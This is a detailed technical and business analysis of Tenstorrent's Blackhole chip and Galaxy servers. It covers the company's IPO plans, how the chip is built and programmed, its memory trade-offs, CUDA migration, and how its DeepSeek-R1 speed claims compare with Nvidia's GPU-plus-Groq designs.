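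Tenstorrent probably decided against a sale mainly because it had the prospect of going public. "Right now our investors are very hot on IPO," Keller told EE Times in June, referring to an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The rival chip maker Cerebras had gone public in May to strong demand, and Keller called its listing and the valuation that followed "helpful". A listing would let early investors cash out without handing the company to a competitor, and a private round could pay for the growth Tenstorrent needed before it could list.

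Keller confirmed in the same interview that Tenstorrent was aiming for an IPO and was building up its supply chain and international presence with that in mind. Tenstorrent said in its October announcement that the new money would serve similar purposes, funding "volume manufacturing and global commercial expansion". Asked whether Tenstorrent would make a good acquisition for a GPU company, Keller said a strategic deal or a joint sales effort was more likely.

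Tenstorrent has given no date for a listing, and no public sign of a filing had appeared by early December 2026. It could already have submitted draft documents to the regulator, because American rules let companies do so confidentially. The company would have to make them public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and they would have to include audited revenue and losses.

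## How the Blackhole chip works and is programmed

Each of the 32 Blackhole chips in a Galaxy server is a grid of more than a hundred small computers called Tensix cores. Every core has its own memory, and software decides what data the core fetches, when, and where it sends the results. On a GPU, the hardware makes many of those decisions. Leaving them to software makes the chip simpler and cheaper but harder to program.

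### Inside a Tensix core

A Tensix core has 1.5 megabytes of SRAM, five small RISC-V processors, a matrix unit, a vector unit and connections to two networks that link it to the rest of the chip. *Libtt* (Moritz and Dong, 2026), which introduces an alternative to some of Tenstorrent's software, describes these parts in detail.

Two of the RISC-V processors move data, with one usually fetching numbers into the core's SRAM and the other sending results out. The remaining three control the separate units that do all of a model's arithmetic. The first loads numbers from SRAM into registers, the tiny memories that feed the arithmetic circuits. The second issues the instructions, and the third stores the results back in SRAM.

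A programmer writes all this as three small programs, called kernels: a reader, a compute kernel and a writer. They run at the same time, so the core can fetch the next numbers while it works on the current ones.

A GPU copes with slow memory by keeping many groups of threads ready and switching to another group whenever one has to wait for data. It also has caches, which automatically keep copies of recently used data nearby. Tenstorrent's *Coming From CUDA* warns programmers used to Nvidia chips that Tensix cores do neither. If a core's reader program falls behind, its arithmetic units sit idle.

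The matrix unit does most of the arithmetic in a language model. It works on tiles, which are blocks of 32 by 32 numbers, and can do 2,048 multiplications and 2,048 additions per clock cycle. Multiplying two tiles takes 16 cycles. The vector unit handles functions that the matrix unit can't, such as exponentials. It is much slower, processing 32 numbers per instruction, but unlike the matrix unit, it keeps the full precision of 32-bit numbers.

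### Following one matrix multiplication

Suppose a layer of a model has a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, and the server is generating text for 32 users at once. The weights form a square of 128 by 128 tiles, and the data for the users' current tokens forms a single row of 128 tiles. One simple plan is to give each of 128 cores one column of weight tiles.

The weights start in DRAM, which connects to the chip along its top and bottom edges. The reader in each core requests its weight tiles, which travel across the on-chip network into that core's SRAM. Every core also needs the same 128 tiles of token data. One core can read them from DRAM and broadcast them to the others, which avoids redundant reads.

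Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TileLoom*, measured the effect of this sharing on the older Wormhole chip, using a compiler they wrote to plan the broadcasts automatically. Without the broadcasts, multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices took about twice as long. The benefit was smaller for larger matrices, because they need more arithmetic for each number fetched.

Once the tiles arrive, each core multiplies a token tile by a weight tile, adds the result to a running total and moves on to the next pair. It finishes one output tile after 128 pairs, which take 2,048 cycles, or 1.5 microseconds at Blackhole's top speed of 1.35 gigahertz. Fetching the whole weight matrix from DRAM takes about 35 microseconds, even at one byte per weight. The matrix units are therefore idle about 96% of the time, which is the decode bottleneck described in the first section, here in a single operation.

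The arithmetic would take just as long with one user as with 32, because a tile always has 32 rows and a single token would leave 31 of them as padding. Moving that padding can multiply data traffic by up to 32, so Moritz and Dong rewrote some of Tenstorrent's kernels to skip it.

The writer then sends the finished tile back to DRAM or straight to a core that needs it next. If several chips share the layer, each may hold only part of a sum, and the chips have to add their parts together. The tiles leave through Ethernet ports along the left and right edges of the chip, enter the neighbouring chip and continue across its network, according to Tenstorrent's *The TT-Metal Architecture*. They don't pass through the server's main processor.

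### Sixteen numbers, one exponent

Tenstorrent quotes the Galaxy's speed in a format called Block FP8, which stores numbers in about half the space of the common 16-bit format BF16. Computers normally store a number such as 6 as 1.5 × 2², keeping the mantissa (1.5) and the exponent (2) separately. BF16 gives every number its own exponent, while Block FP8 uses one exponent for a group of 16 numbers. Each number then needs only 8 bits, for its sign and mantissa, and the shared exponent adds 8 bits to the whole group, for an average of 8.5 bits per number.

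Tenstorrent's *Data Formats and Math Fidelity* sets out the conversion. The software finds the largest exponent in the group and shifts the digits of the other numbers to match it. For example, take a group whose largest number is 6. The shared exponent is 2, and seven binary digits are available for each number. The first digit is worth 4 and the last is worth 0.0625, so everything in the group becomes a multiple of 0.0625:

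| Original number | Nearest multiple | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96 × 0.0625 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 24 × 0.0625 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 5 × 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 0.02 | 0 × 0.0625 | 0 |

The large numbers are unchanged, but 0.3 is now 4% too high and 0.02 has been rounded to zero. This rounding does little harm when the numbers in a group are of similar size, but one unusually large number makes the other 15 less accurate.

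The matrix unit can also trade precision for speed when it multiplies. *Tenstorrent Wormhole Series Part 7*, a technical blog post, explains that the multiplier in Wormhole takes seven digits from one number and five from the other. It needs two passes to use all the digits of a Block FP8 number and four for a 16-bit number. Programmers can save time by skipping any of the extra passes if they can accept the error.

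This matters for the Galaxy's headline speed of 23 petaflops, or 719 teraflops (trillion operations a second) per chip. The server's SRAM figure implies that each chip has about 130 working cores. At 1.35 gigahertz, 130 matrix units reach 719 teraflops only if they make a single pass. Blackhole's multiplier seems to work like Wormhole's, since Moritz and Dong also describe four passes for a full 16-bit multiplication. So the 23 petaflops appears to be the speed at reduced precision, and using every digit of a Block FP8 number would roughly halve it to 11.5 petaflops.

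At that speed, prefill for the 10,000-token contract in the first section would take at least 122 milliseconds instead of 61, but decode for a single user would be no slower.

Tenstorrent lists its previous server, the 32-chip Wormhole Galaxy, at 5.2 petaflops in Block FP8, which matches its speed with two passes. The Blackhole server is 4.4 times as fast according to the published figures, but it would be only about 2.2 times as fast if both servers used two passes.

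### Cheap memory and an older process

The figures for one chip are the server's specifications divided by 32. The most detailed Nvidia figures in recent research are for the H100, a GPU from 2022. The table's figures for the H100 NVL come from *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), except the memory size, which comes from Nvidia's specifications, and the manufacturing process, which comes from *Numerical Kernels on a Spatial Accelerator* (Taylor, Long and colleagues, 2026).

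| | Blackhole in a Galaxy | Nvidia H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in BF16 | about 180 teraflops | 835 teraflops |
| On-chip memory | 194 MB | about 90 MB |
| Main memory | 32 GB of GDDR6 | 94 GB of HBM3 |
| Main memory bandwidth | 0.5 TB/s | 3.9 TB/s |
| Process | 6 nm | 4 nm |

The 180 teraflops is the speed with all four passes. The H100's on-chip memory is 60 megabytes of shared cache and up to 30 megabytes inside its 132 processors, not counting registers. Newer Nvidia chips are much further ahead in memory. The B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, about 16 times a Blackhole's. An entire Galaxy has about the same memory bandwidth as two B300s.

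HBM is fast because each stack of memory chips has at least 1,024 data wires. These wires are too fine for an ordinary circuit board, so manufacturers mount the stacks and the processor side by side on a piece of silicon called an interposer. This advanced packaging is expensive, and few suppliers can do it at scale. Blackhole's GDDR6 chips sit on the circuit board and connect to the processor through only 256 data wires in total, although each wire carries more data than an HBM wire does.

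Keller's case for GDDR6 is mainly about cost. Nvidia's newest GPUs have more than one large piece of silicon in each package, and Keller said of such designs at the May launch event, "That will never be cheap" (Tenstorrent). Using GDDR6 also means Tenstorrent doesn't have to compete with much bigger buyers for HBM and interposers. The 6-nanometre process is a generation behind Nvidia's, so it is cheaper and well proven. Futurum Group's *Tenstorrent’s Galaxy Blackhole* lists air cooling and direct Ethernet connections as further savings.

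These choices slow down decode, the stage in which a model generates text. Moritz and Dong ran the same serving software on one Blackhole card and on Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip with HBM and 3.2 times Blackhole's memory bandwidth. The TPU generated text for a single user 2.8 to 3.2 times as fast. The two chips used their bandwidth about equally well, so Blackhole was slower mainly because it had less.

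Since January 2026, Tenstorrent has sold its p150 cards with 120 working cores instead of 140, and a firmware update cut existing cards to the same number. Losing 14% of the cores reduced performance on typical work by only about 1 to 2%, according to Tenstorrent's *Release notes 19.5*.

The older process also uses more power for the same work. A Galaxy averages 8 to 10 kilowatts, or 250 to 310 watts per chip, including the chip's share of the server. The H100 has a limit of 350 watts, excluding its server, and offers almost eight times the memory bandwidth of a Blackhole chip.

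Blackhole makes up for some of this with its large SRAM and its network links. Its ten 400-gigabit Ethernet links can carry 0.5 terabytes a second in each direction. Tenstorrent's figure of 32 terabytes a second for the server counts both directions. A chip can send data to its neighbours about as fast as it can read from its own DRAM, which makes it practical to spread a model over many chips and combine their memory bandwidth. Tenstorrent relies on this to compete on speed.

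### Four ways to program it

Tenstorrent's software has four main layers, and programmers can work at any of them. It is all open source. Tenstorrent matches most of the layers to Nvidia software in its guide for CUDA programmers, and Tenstorrent's *Introduction to tt-lang* adds the comparison with Triton:

| Layer | What the programmer writes | Closest equivalent on Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| TT-Forge | An ordinary model in PyTorch or JAX | PyTorch's own compiler |
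| TT-NN | Python calls to ready-made operations | The cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries |
| TT-Lang | New kernels in Python | Triton |
| TT-Metalium, or TT-Metal | New kernels in C++ | CUDA C++ |

Most researchers write models in PyTorch or JAX. The TT-Forge compiler translates these models into TT-NN operations, and TT-NN runs kernels written in TT-Metalium. TT-Lang, the newest layer, is for programmers who need an operation that TT-NN lacks but would rather not write C++.

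Custom kernels matter because they allow fusion, combining several operations into one program. Even a small program takes 2 to 5 microseconds to run on Blackhole, and one 27-billion-weight model runs more than 1,000 programs per decode step. Moritz and Dong give this as a reason to fuse operations wherever possible. Separate programs also often write their results to DRAM and read them back, which uses up the chip's scarcest resource.

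Because Tenstorrent's code is open source, outsiders have been able to improve it. Moritz and Dong made nearly 400 patches, changing over 50,000 lines, so that existing PyTorch and JAX programs would run without modification. Customers can't patch Nvidia's closed libraries this way, but nearly 400 patches is a lot of fixing for a product already on sale.

### Why CUDA keeps its users

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Over almost twenty years, programmers have written a huge amount of code for it, much of it tuned to Nvidia's hardware. Anyone moving to another chip has to replace that code, find substitutes for the libraries it calls and learn new tools. Tenstorrent admits in its guide that its own software is "young and moving fast", and the company has already had to retire one way of running PyTorch models.

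Translating the code automatically is difficult because a CUDA program describes what each thread computes, but leaves out details that a Blackhole program has to specify, such as which core should hold which data and whether a reader or a compute kernel should do a given step. In *Annotation-Driven Migration of CUDA Programs to Tenstorrent Blackhole*, Ohno and Takamaeda-Yamazaki (2026) built a compiler that makes these choices by default and lets the programmer override them with annotations.

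Ohno and Takamaeda-Yamazaki tested these choices on three scientific programs, and the best settings made one of them 4.2 times as fast as it was with the defaults. A setting that helped in one case could hurt performance in another. The compiler handles only a limited kind of CUDA program, whose data fits in the cores' SRAM, and the researchers had to edit two of the three programs by hand first.

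Tenstorrent is much more optimistic. Stan Sokorac, who leads its work on running a wide range of models, said in May that TT-Lang and AI coding tools could convert CUDA kernels "in seconds", and that any software moat in the industry had been "completely demolished" (Tenstorrent). The argument has some basis, because a Tensix kernel specifies exactly which data arrives and which leaves, so an AI agent can check its work against that. But an example from Tenstorrent shows useful, low-cost work that is still far from conversion in seconds. An agent made 60 attempts to speed up an image-recognition model and kept 19 of its changes. It reverted the rest because they were slower, ran out of memory, lost accuracy or crashed.

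Inference depends less on CUDA than research does. Most companies that serve an open-weight model never write a kernel. They use PyTorch or a serving program such as vLLM, and mostly care whether the model runs and what it costs. Tenstorrent has a version of vLLM for its chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that Tenstorrent chips had no production-ready equivalent of vLLM in early 2026, and calls the maturity of the software the "binding constraint". The first claim looks out of date, at least for the models that Tenstorrent has adapted. The second is still fair, because developers usually write kernels for new kinds of model on Nvidia GPUs first.

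### What researchers have measured

Most academic tests of Tenstorrent chips use Wormhole and run scientific programs, not language models. These tests are more useful for judging how hard the chips are to program than for predicting the speed of a Galaxy.

Taylor and colleagues wrote a solver for the large systems of equations that come up in physics simulations. They ran it on 56 cores of one Wormhole chip and compared it with an H100:

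| Chip and precision | Time per step |
|---|---|
| H100, 32-bit | 0.28 milliseconds |
| Wormhole, 16-bit | 1.20 milliseconds |
| Wormhole, 32-bit | 2.45 milliseconds |

Wormhole was 4.3 times slower than the H100 with 16-bit numbers and 8.8 times slower with 32-bit numbers. The paper presents this as encouraging because Wormhole is made on an older process and has only 7% of the H100's DRAM bandwidth. But the Wormhole solver kept its data in SRAM, so the difference in DRAM bandwidth had little effect. The 32-bit result is the fairer comparison, because the 16-bit result compares low-precision arithmetic on one chip with higher-precision arithmetic on the other.

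Much of the programming effort went into arranging data in tiles. The solver has to add each point in a grid to its neighbours, but the matrix unit can only add numbers at the same position in two tiles. To line up a point with its neighbour on the left or right, the programmers had to flip the tile on its diagonal, shift it by a row and flip it back. The work inside each core, including this shuffling and the additions, took far longer than sending data between cores.

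Other results vary widely. *Exploring spectral element methods on the Tenstorrent RISC-V accelerator* (2026) reports that a first version of a different physics program ran more slowly on Wormhole than on a single CPU core, and that using more Tensix cores hardly helped. On a larger problem, it was only slightly faster than the CPU core. *Programming RISC-V accelerators via Fortran* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which Grayskull, Tenstorrent's first-generation chip, matched a 24-core Intel server processor on a scientific program and used a fifth of the energy. The same paper says programmers must "significantly recast their applications" to get such results.

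Debugging is also a problem. Even Tenstorrent's own tools don't show everything that happens inside a running kernel, according to *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (2026), which presents a simulator that shows more.

Blackhole adds 16 larger RISC-V processors that can run Linux. *Stencil Computations on Tenstorrent Wormhole* (2026) predicts that these will avoid many of the slow exchanges between the chip and the server's main processor that limited the paper's own programs.

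The tests by Li and colleagues are closer to what Tenstorrent's customers do, because they cover operations from AI models and include Blackhole. TT-NN's matrix multiplication reached about 70% of the hardware's peak on average, a good result. For one form of attention, the step in which a model works out how relevant each token is to the others, Li and colleagues' compiler ran almost twice as fast as TT-NN on the same Blackhole chip, because TT-NN kept rereading data from DRAM that it could have reused. For the form of attention used in decode, TT-NN was about 15% faster than their compiler. So Tenstorrent's engineers had tuned the operations they cared about most, but others could still be made much faster.

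### What "90% of models" means

Tenstorrent says on its website that 90% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, "just work" on its hardware. Sokorac said in May that the figure comes from an automated system of AI agents that picks random models from the site, adapts them to Tenstorrent's chips, compiles them and tests their accuracy. After thousands of models, the pass rate had held steady at 90%. Hugging Face had 2.8 million models at the time, so Tenstorrent estimates that about 2.5 million of them would run.

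The sample of 2,000 models is large enough. If they were picked at random, the margin of error would be only a bit over one percentage point. It is harder to tell what counts as a pass, because Tenstorrent hasn't published the list of models, the accuracy they needed or the reasons for the failures. If an AI agent has to adapt a model before it runs, "just work" is an overstatement, unless customers can use the same agents.

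A random sample also gives little weight to the models that matter commercially. Many of the models on Hugging Face are small, and many are variants of the same few designs. A model that almost nobody uses counts as much as the latest DeepSeek. A customer who wants to serve a particular new model can't count on a 90% chance that it will run, because new designs are the most likely to need operations that TT-NN lacks.

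Most importantly, the test doesn't measure speed. A model can pass by chaining together existing operations, however slowly they run. Li and colleagues measured how much slower this can be for the central operation in Mamba, a type of language model that doesn't rely on standard attention. TT-NN had no fused version of that operation, so they assembled it from existing ones. Their own fused kernel was 16 times as fast on Blackhole, but both versions would pass the test. The test's description also doesn't mention long prompts or large batches, where a commercial service spends most of its time.

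Moritz and Dong ran the closest thing to an outside check, using JAX's test suite on the part of TT-Forge that connects it to JAX and PyTorch. It passed about 70% of the tests that ran, while their patched version passed 94%. With the newest version of JAX, Tenstorrent's software crashed at startup. Moritz and Dong have a competing product to promote, and they used a development version from August. The suite also checks many unusual cases that arise in few models, so the 70% score doesn't contradict the 90% claim. They also compared their software with Tenstorrent's version of vLLM, which uses hand-adapted models. On a single Blackhole chip, Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open-weight model, ran at 22 tokens a second with Tenstorrent's software and 43 with Moritz and Dong's, though the two stored some of the weights at different precisions.

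## How Galaxy servers run a large model

A Galaxy server is about 26 centimetres high and weighs 119 kilograms. It has 32 Blackhole chips and one ordinary AMD processor, which runs the operating system and assigns work to the chips. One server is enough for many open-weight models, but the largest models run much faster on several. In April 2026, Ward-Foxton reported that typical customers were deploying clusters of 4 to 32 servers.

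Tenstorrent used 16 servers for its fastest demonstrations of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The figures for one server come from Tenstorrent's *Run Anything, Fast*, and the others are multiples of them:

| | One Galaxy | Four Galaxies | 16 Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackhole chips | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Peak speed in Block FP8 | 23 petaflops | 92 petaflops | 368 petaflops |
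| SRAM | 6.2 GB | 25 GB | 99 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 2.9 PB/s | 11.6 PB/s | 46 PB/s |
| DRAM | 1 TB | 4 TB | 16 TB |
| DRAM bandwidth | 16 TB/s | 64 TB/s | 256 TB/s |
| Average power | 8–10 kW | 32–40 kW | 128–160 kW |

### A network without switches

Each Galaxy has up to 56 Ethernet ports for connecting to other Galaxies. Each port carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second in each direction, so 56 ports have a combined bandwidth of 11.2 terabytes a second, counting both directions. Tenstorrent's product page gives this figure, but its April 2026 announcement incorrectly gave 11.2 gigabytes a second.

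A Galaxy can therefore send data to other servers about a third as fast as it can read its own DRAM. Keller told EE Times that a GPU server might have only eight external ports. That is true of a typical eight-GPU server, but it leaves out Nvidia's NVL72 systems, which connect 72 GPUs through Nvidia's own NVLink.

Tenstorrent connects its Galaxy servers directly with cables, without the Ethernet switches that most large clusters use, which are separate boxes that forward data to the right server. Four Galaxies form a quad, and cables connect every quad to every other quad to make a supercluster. Tenstorrent's software routes data either straight from one Galaxy to another or through a third. An idle quad can act as a switch for the others. Alex Nataros of Cirrascale, a cloud company that offers Galaxy servers, said at the May launch event that removing the switches made models cheaper to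 serve (Tenstorrent).

The drawback is that every new quad needs a connection to all the existing ones. Sixteen Galaxies make four quads, so each quad has three neighbours. The 36-Galaxy superclusters that Tenstorrent was running in May have nine quads, each with eight neighbours. A quad has at most 224 ports. Even if it used all of them to connect to other quads, it would have 74 for each of three neighbours but only 28 for each of eight. As the cluster grows, the direct bandwidth between any two quads shrinks and more traffic has to pass through other servers. Tenstorrent says its design scales to thousands of servers, far more than the 36 in these superclusters.

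### Where 671 billion weights go

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to small networks called experts. Each of 58 layers has 256 experts and uses eight of them for each token. The experts hold about 654 billion weights in total. The other 17 billion, which include the attention weights, are used for every token. Each token therefore uses the 17 billion shared weights and 8/256 of the expert weights, or about 37 billion altogether. Nvidia also gives 671 billion total weights and 37 billion per token for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based.

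At one byte per weight, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, almost seven times the SRAM of 16 Galaxies. Holding it in SRAM would require about 108 Galaxies, or nearly 3,500 chips, with no space left for working data. But it fits in the DRAM of a single Galaxy, with about a third of the memory left for users' KV caches.

Keller considers this a major advantage over chips that rely on SRAM, such as those from Cerebras and from Groq, whose technology Nvidia has licensed. He told EE Times that such chips can run big models but "just need a lot of hardware". Someone who buys a single Galaxy can run DeepSeek-R1 slowly, then add servers to make it faster.

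Tenstorrent's *Recap of TT-Deploy* instead says that a system of four Galaxies "fits the active model and KV cache entirely into on-chip SRAM". Four Galaxies have only 25 gigabytes of SRAM, less than the 37 gigabytes of weights that a single token uses. Perhaps "four" refers to four superclusters of four servers each, which would have 99 gigabytes. Even then, the chips couldn't load the active weights just once, because the next token will use different experts. Keller also told EE Times that the KV cache is in DRAM. Tenstorrent's *Fastest Large-Context LLM Inference* says that decode uses both SRAM and DRAM, which is much more plausible.

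### How fast could 16 servers generate text?

EE Times reports a batch size of 32 for the 16-server demonstration. The fastest possible decode speed depends on how many weights the servers must read to produce one new token for each of the 32 users.

The model sends each token to eight of a layer's 256 experts, so a token has a 31/32 chance of skipping any particular expert. If the model uses its experts evenly and chooses them independently for each user, the chance that all 32 users' tokens skip that expert is (31/32)³², or about 36%. The servers therefore have to read the other 64% of the experts, which is 417 gigabytes, plus 17 gigabytes of shared weights.

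Reading 434 gigabytes at 256 terabytes a second takes 1.7 milliseconds. This limits each user to about 590 tokens a second, or about 19,000 a second for all 32 users combined. Tenstorrent advertises up to 350 tokens a second per user, which is 59% of the limit. The memory bandwidth is therefore enough for the advertised speed, at least if all 512 chips work on every token at once.

The chips would all read equal amounts only if the software spread every expert over all 512 of them, so that each chip held about 86,000 of an expert's 44 million weights. It would be simpler to give each expert in a layer its own pair of chips. But chips whose experts aren't picked would then sit idle, and the layer would take as long as if every expert had been picked, which would lower the limit to about 380 tokens a second.

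Long conversations also lower the limit. DeepSeek compresses its KV cache, storing 576 numbers per token in each of the model's 61 layers. At one byte each, they take up 35 kilobytes per token, about a fifth as much as in the 70-billion-weight example in the first section. A user with 100,000 tokens of context still needs 3.5 gigabytes, and 32 such users need 112 gigabytes. Reading all of that at every step would reduce the original limit of 590 to about 470.

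The chips also have to combine their results at least twice per layer, after attention and after the experts, which makes at least 122 exchanges for each token. If each exchange took 5 microseconds and the chips did no computing in the meantime, the exchanges would add 0.6 milliseconds per token and reduce the limit from 590 to about 430 tokens per second. At 10 microseconds each, the limit would be about 340. Tenstorrent says in a May 2026 slide deck that its programs can overlap this communication with computing, which would avoid some of the delay.

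For a single user, the exchanges would take longer than reading the weights from memory. Sixteen Galaxies could read the 37 gigabytes of weights in 0.15 milliseconds, but 122 exchanges at 5 microseconds each would take 0.6 milliseconds. Adding servers would shorten the reading time but not the exchange time, which might increase.

Storing the experts at half a byte per weight would nearly double the limit, with some loss of accuracy. Speculative decoding could also raise it. A small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so one step can produce more than one token. Tenstorrent's benchmark announcement doesn't give the precision of the weights or mention speculative decoding, so we can't infer from 350 tokens a second how efficiently the servers used their memory.

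### Splitting the layers into stages

In pipelining, a system divides the model's layers into stages and gives each stage its own chips, instead of using every chip for every layer. The chips in a stage exchange data mostly with one another and pass their result to the next stage, so each exchange involves far fewer chips. But a token can use the memory bandwidth of only one stage at a time.

With four stages, each stage holds a quarter of the weights and has a quarter of the bandwidth, so it still takes 1.7 milliseconds to process a batch of 32. A token has to go through all four stages, which takes 6.8 milliseconds and limits each user to 147 tokens a second. While one stage processes a batch, the other three can process other batches, so the system could serve 128 users with the same total output as before.

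An operator who wants to serve only 32 users can split them into four groups of eight and keep one group in each stage. Eight users pick far fewer experts than 32, so each stage finishes sooner. These are the limits for each user, in tokens a second, with all the weights in DRAM and short conversations:

| Stages | All 32 users in one group | 32 users split evenly among the stages |
|---|---|---|
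| 1 | 590 | 590 |
| 4 | 147 | 390 |
| 16 | 37 | 280 |
| 32 | 18 | 210 |

Tenstorrent has published little about which arrangement it uses. *Fastest Large-Context LLM Inference* describes decode as using "on-chip SRAM and DRAM pipelined across servers", which suggests at least some pipelining, but doesn't give the number of stages. Keller attributed the speed to splitting large blocks of data across hundreds of chips, which suggests fewer, larger stages.

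The simplest reading of "pipelined across servers" is that each server is one stage. That makes 16 stages and a limit of about 280 tokens a second, below the 350 that Tenstorrent advertises. SRAM could make up the difference. The 17 gigabytes of shared weights would fill only about a sixth of the 16 servers' SRAM, and every group of users needs them at every step. Keeping them there would raise the limit to about 400 tokens a second, because each stage would then read only experts from DRAM. (With a single stage, the same change would raise the limit only from 590 to about 610, because one read of the shared weights already serves all 32 users.)

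This arrangement would only just fit both Tenstorrent's description and its advertised speed. If all 32 users had 100,000 tokens of context, the limit would fall to about 340. Fewer stages or smaller weights would also fit, so the actual design is uncertain.

In vLLM's *Serving LLMs on Tenstorrent Hardware* (2026), Tenstorrent's engineers introduced a plugin that connects the serving program vLLM to the company's chips. The chips in a server divide up each layer of the model, and the whole server runs a single compiled program for each step. That program includes the exchanges between chips, so the main processor only has to start each step and collect the result. The engineers contrast this with GPU systems, where the main processor requests exchanges layer by layer. This slightly overstates the difference, because GPU software can also record a sequence of operations and replay it.

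The plugin supports DeepSeek-V3, but as of September 2026 it couldn't spread a model over several servers or use speculative decoding. The 16-server demonstration must therefore have used different software, and a customer who installs the standard plugin shouldn't expect the same speed.

### One kind of chip or two

Nvidia, by contrast, combines two kinds of chip for fast decode. In *Tenstorrent goes general-purpose in an age of AI specialization*, Harold called the Galaxy launch "a shot across the bows of disaggregated inference", meaning systems like Nvidia's.

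Nvidia's design splits decode between GPUs and Groq chips, though it is often described as using GPUs for prefill and Groq chips for decode. The GPUs do the prefill, keep the KV cache and calculate attention for each new token, while the Groq chips run the experts. Data passes back and forth between them for each token.

Nvidia sells the Groq chips in a rack called the LPX. On paper, 16 Galaxies and one LPX rack are surprisingly similar:

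| | 16 Galaxies | One LPX rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 512 | 256 |
| Peak speed | 368 petaflops | 315 petaflops |
| SRAM | 99 GB | 128 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 46 PB/s | 40 PB/s |
| Bandwidth between chips | 512 TB/s | 640 TB/s |
| DRAM | 16 TB, beside the chips | up to 8 TB, shared by groups of eight chips |

The main difference is that Groq's chips need other hardware to handle prefill and hold the KV cache, while the 16 Galaxies do both themselves. According to EE Times, one rack of Groq chips needs about three racks of Nvidia's GPUs and other processors, roughly one for prefill and two for the KV cache. The Galaxies would fill a little over two standard racks.

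The best argument for specialised hardware is the idle arithmetic capacity described in the first section. At peak speed, 16 Galaxies could do the arithmetic of one decode step for 32 DeepSeek users in 6 microseconds, but reading the weights takes at least 1,700 microseconds. During decode, the customer therefore uses less than 1% of the arithmetic capacity they paid for.

The Groq chips are a much better match for this work. With 32 users, each expert in use serves an average of only 1.6 tokens per step, which takes about three operations per byte of weights. The Groq chips can do about eight operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte from SRAM, compared with about 1,440 for a Galaxy fetching from DRAM. But the Groq figure applies only when the weights are in SRAM, and at one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1's experts would fill more than five LPX racks.

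Nvidia claims that its newest GPUs, when combined with LPX, can produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its older GB200 systems, at 400 tokens a second per user on a model with two trillion weights. Some of that gain must come from the newer GPUs, and GPUs alone are inefficient at the speed Nvidia chose. The comparison supports Nvidia's basic point that chips designed for large batches are a poor choice for very fast answers, but it doesn't show how LPX would perform against Tenstorrent.

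On shared hardware, one user's prompt can also interrupt another's answer. With Tenstorrent's vLLM plugin, each step is either all prefill or all decode. The software cuts long prompts into chunks and runs decode steps between them, but no one gets a new token until the current chunk finishes. If a long prompt took 4 seconds to process in 16 chunks, users who had been getting a token every 3 milliseconds would see repeated pauses of a quarter of a second.

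For some models, the plugin divides a server's users into four groups with separate KV caches. All four groups have to do the same kind of work at each step, so a new prompt in one can delay the other three. Tenstorrent's engineers say the hardware would allow a future version to mix different kinds of work in the same step.

The largest GPU operators avoid such pauses by running prefill and decode on separate machines. Tenstorrent's customers can do this too, since either phase can run anywhere in a supercluster. They would have to move each user's KV cache between servers, but sending 3.5 gigabytes over a single port takes only about 35 milliseconds. Because all the machines are the same, an operator with 36 Galaxies could use 20 for prefill when users are submitting long documents, then switch most of them to decode when users want long answers. Nvidia's customers, by contrast, have to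 decide how many Groq racks they need when they buy them.

This is also the strongest part of Keller's argument that specialised hardware ages badly. DeepSeek's V3.2 model reads only selected parts of a long KV cache, which reduces the work that Nvidia's design gives to the GPUs. A ratio of GPUs to Groq chips that suited R1 might therefore be wrong for V3.2. Keller goes too far when he says that specialised hardware "is not going to work" as models change. Nvidia's GPUs can still run any model by themselves, so only the Groq racks would be at risk. Nvidia also suggests using those racks to quickly generate the guesses in speculative decoding.

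Keller also argues that large chips run short of edge, where most links to other chips go. He cites Rent's Rule, an observation from IBM in the 1960s that the number of connections a block of logic needs grows more slowly than the amount of logic in it. In a typical form of the rule, the number of connections grows as the amount of logic to the power of 0.7, so a chip with four times as much logic needs about 2.6 times as many connections. But quadrupling a chip's area only doubles the length of its edge. Four medium-sized chips have twice as much edge as one large chip of the same total area, which is a good reason to build a system from 512 Blackholes.

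Rent's Rule can also justify building one large chip. By its formula, four smaller chips need about 1.5 times as many external connections in total as one large chip, and sending data between chips takes more time and energy than moving it within one. Cerebras avoids much of that traffic by making a single chip the size of an entire silicon wafer. Rent's Rule explains why communication is so important, but it isn't enough to determine the best chip size.

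Tenstorrent and Nvidia disagree less than their marketing suggests. Amr El-Ashmawi, a Tenstorrent vice president, said in GamesBeat's *Tenstorrent enables AI at scale with Tenstorrent Galaxy Blackhole platform* that GPUs can already handle "commodity" tokens in large batches. Tenstorrent wants customers who will pay more for fast answers, and Nvidia designed LPX for the same customers.

Keller told EE Times that one Tenstorrent customer, which he didn't name, connected Galaxy servers to GPUs it already owned and got two to three times as many tokens per second. He said that buying only Tenstorrent servers would have been cheaper, but that turning the combination into a product was a "maybe".

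## Speed and cost per token, claimed and tested

Tenstorrent says that 16 Galaxy servers can run DeepSeek-R1 at more than 350 tokens a second for each of 32 users. It presented this figure at its launch event in San Francisco on 1 May 2026, along with a four-second wait for the first token. Its cost claims depend on the same figure, because each token is cheaper if a machine produces more of them for the same money. Tenstorrent ran the test itself, and no outside test had appeared by early December.

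### Was it 300, 308 or 350?

Futurum Group reported that Tenstorrent demonstrated 308 tokens a second per user at the launch, with a 350 version "coming soon". In Tenstorrent's account of the event, Jasmina Vasiljevic, who leads its AI software teams, said the 350 version would ship in two weeks, so 308 was probably what the software could do that day. But three days earlier, Tenstorrent had claimed "up to 350+" in a press release about a product it described as generally available.

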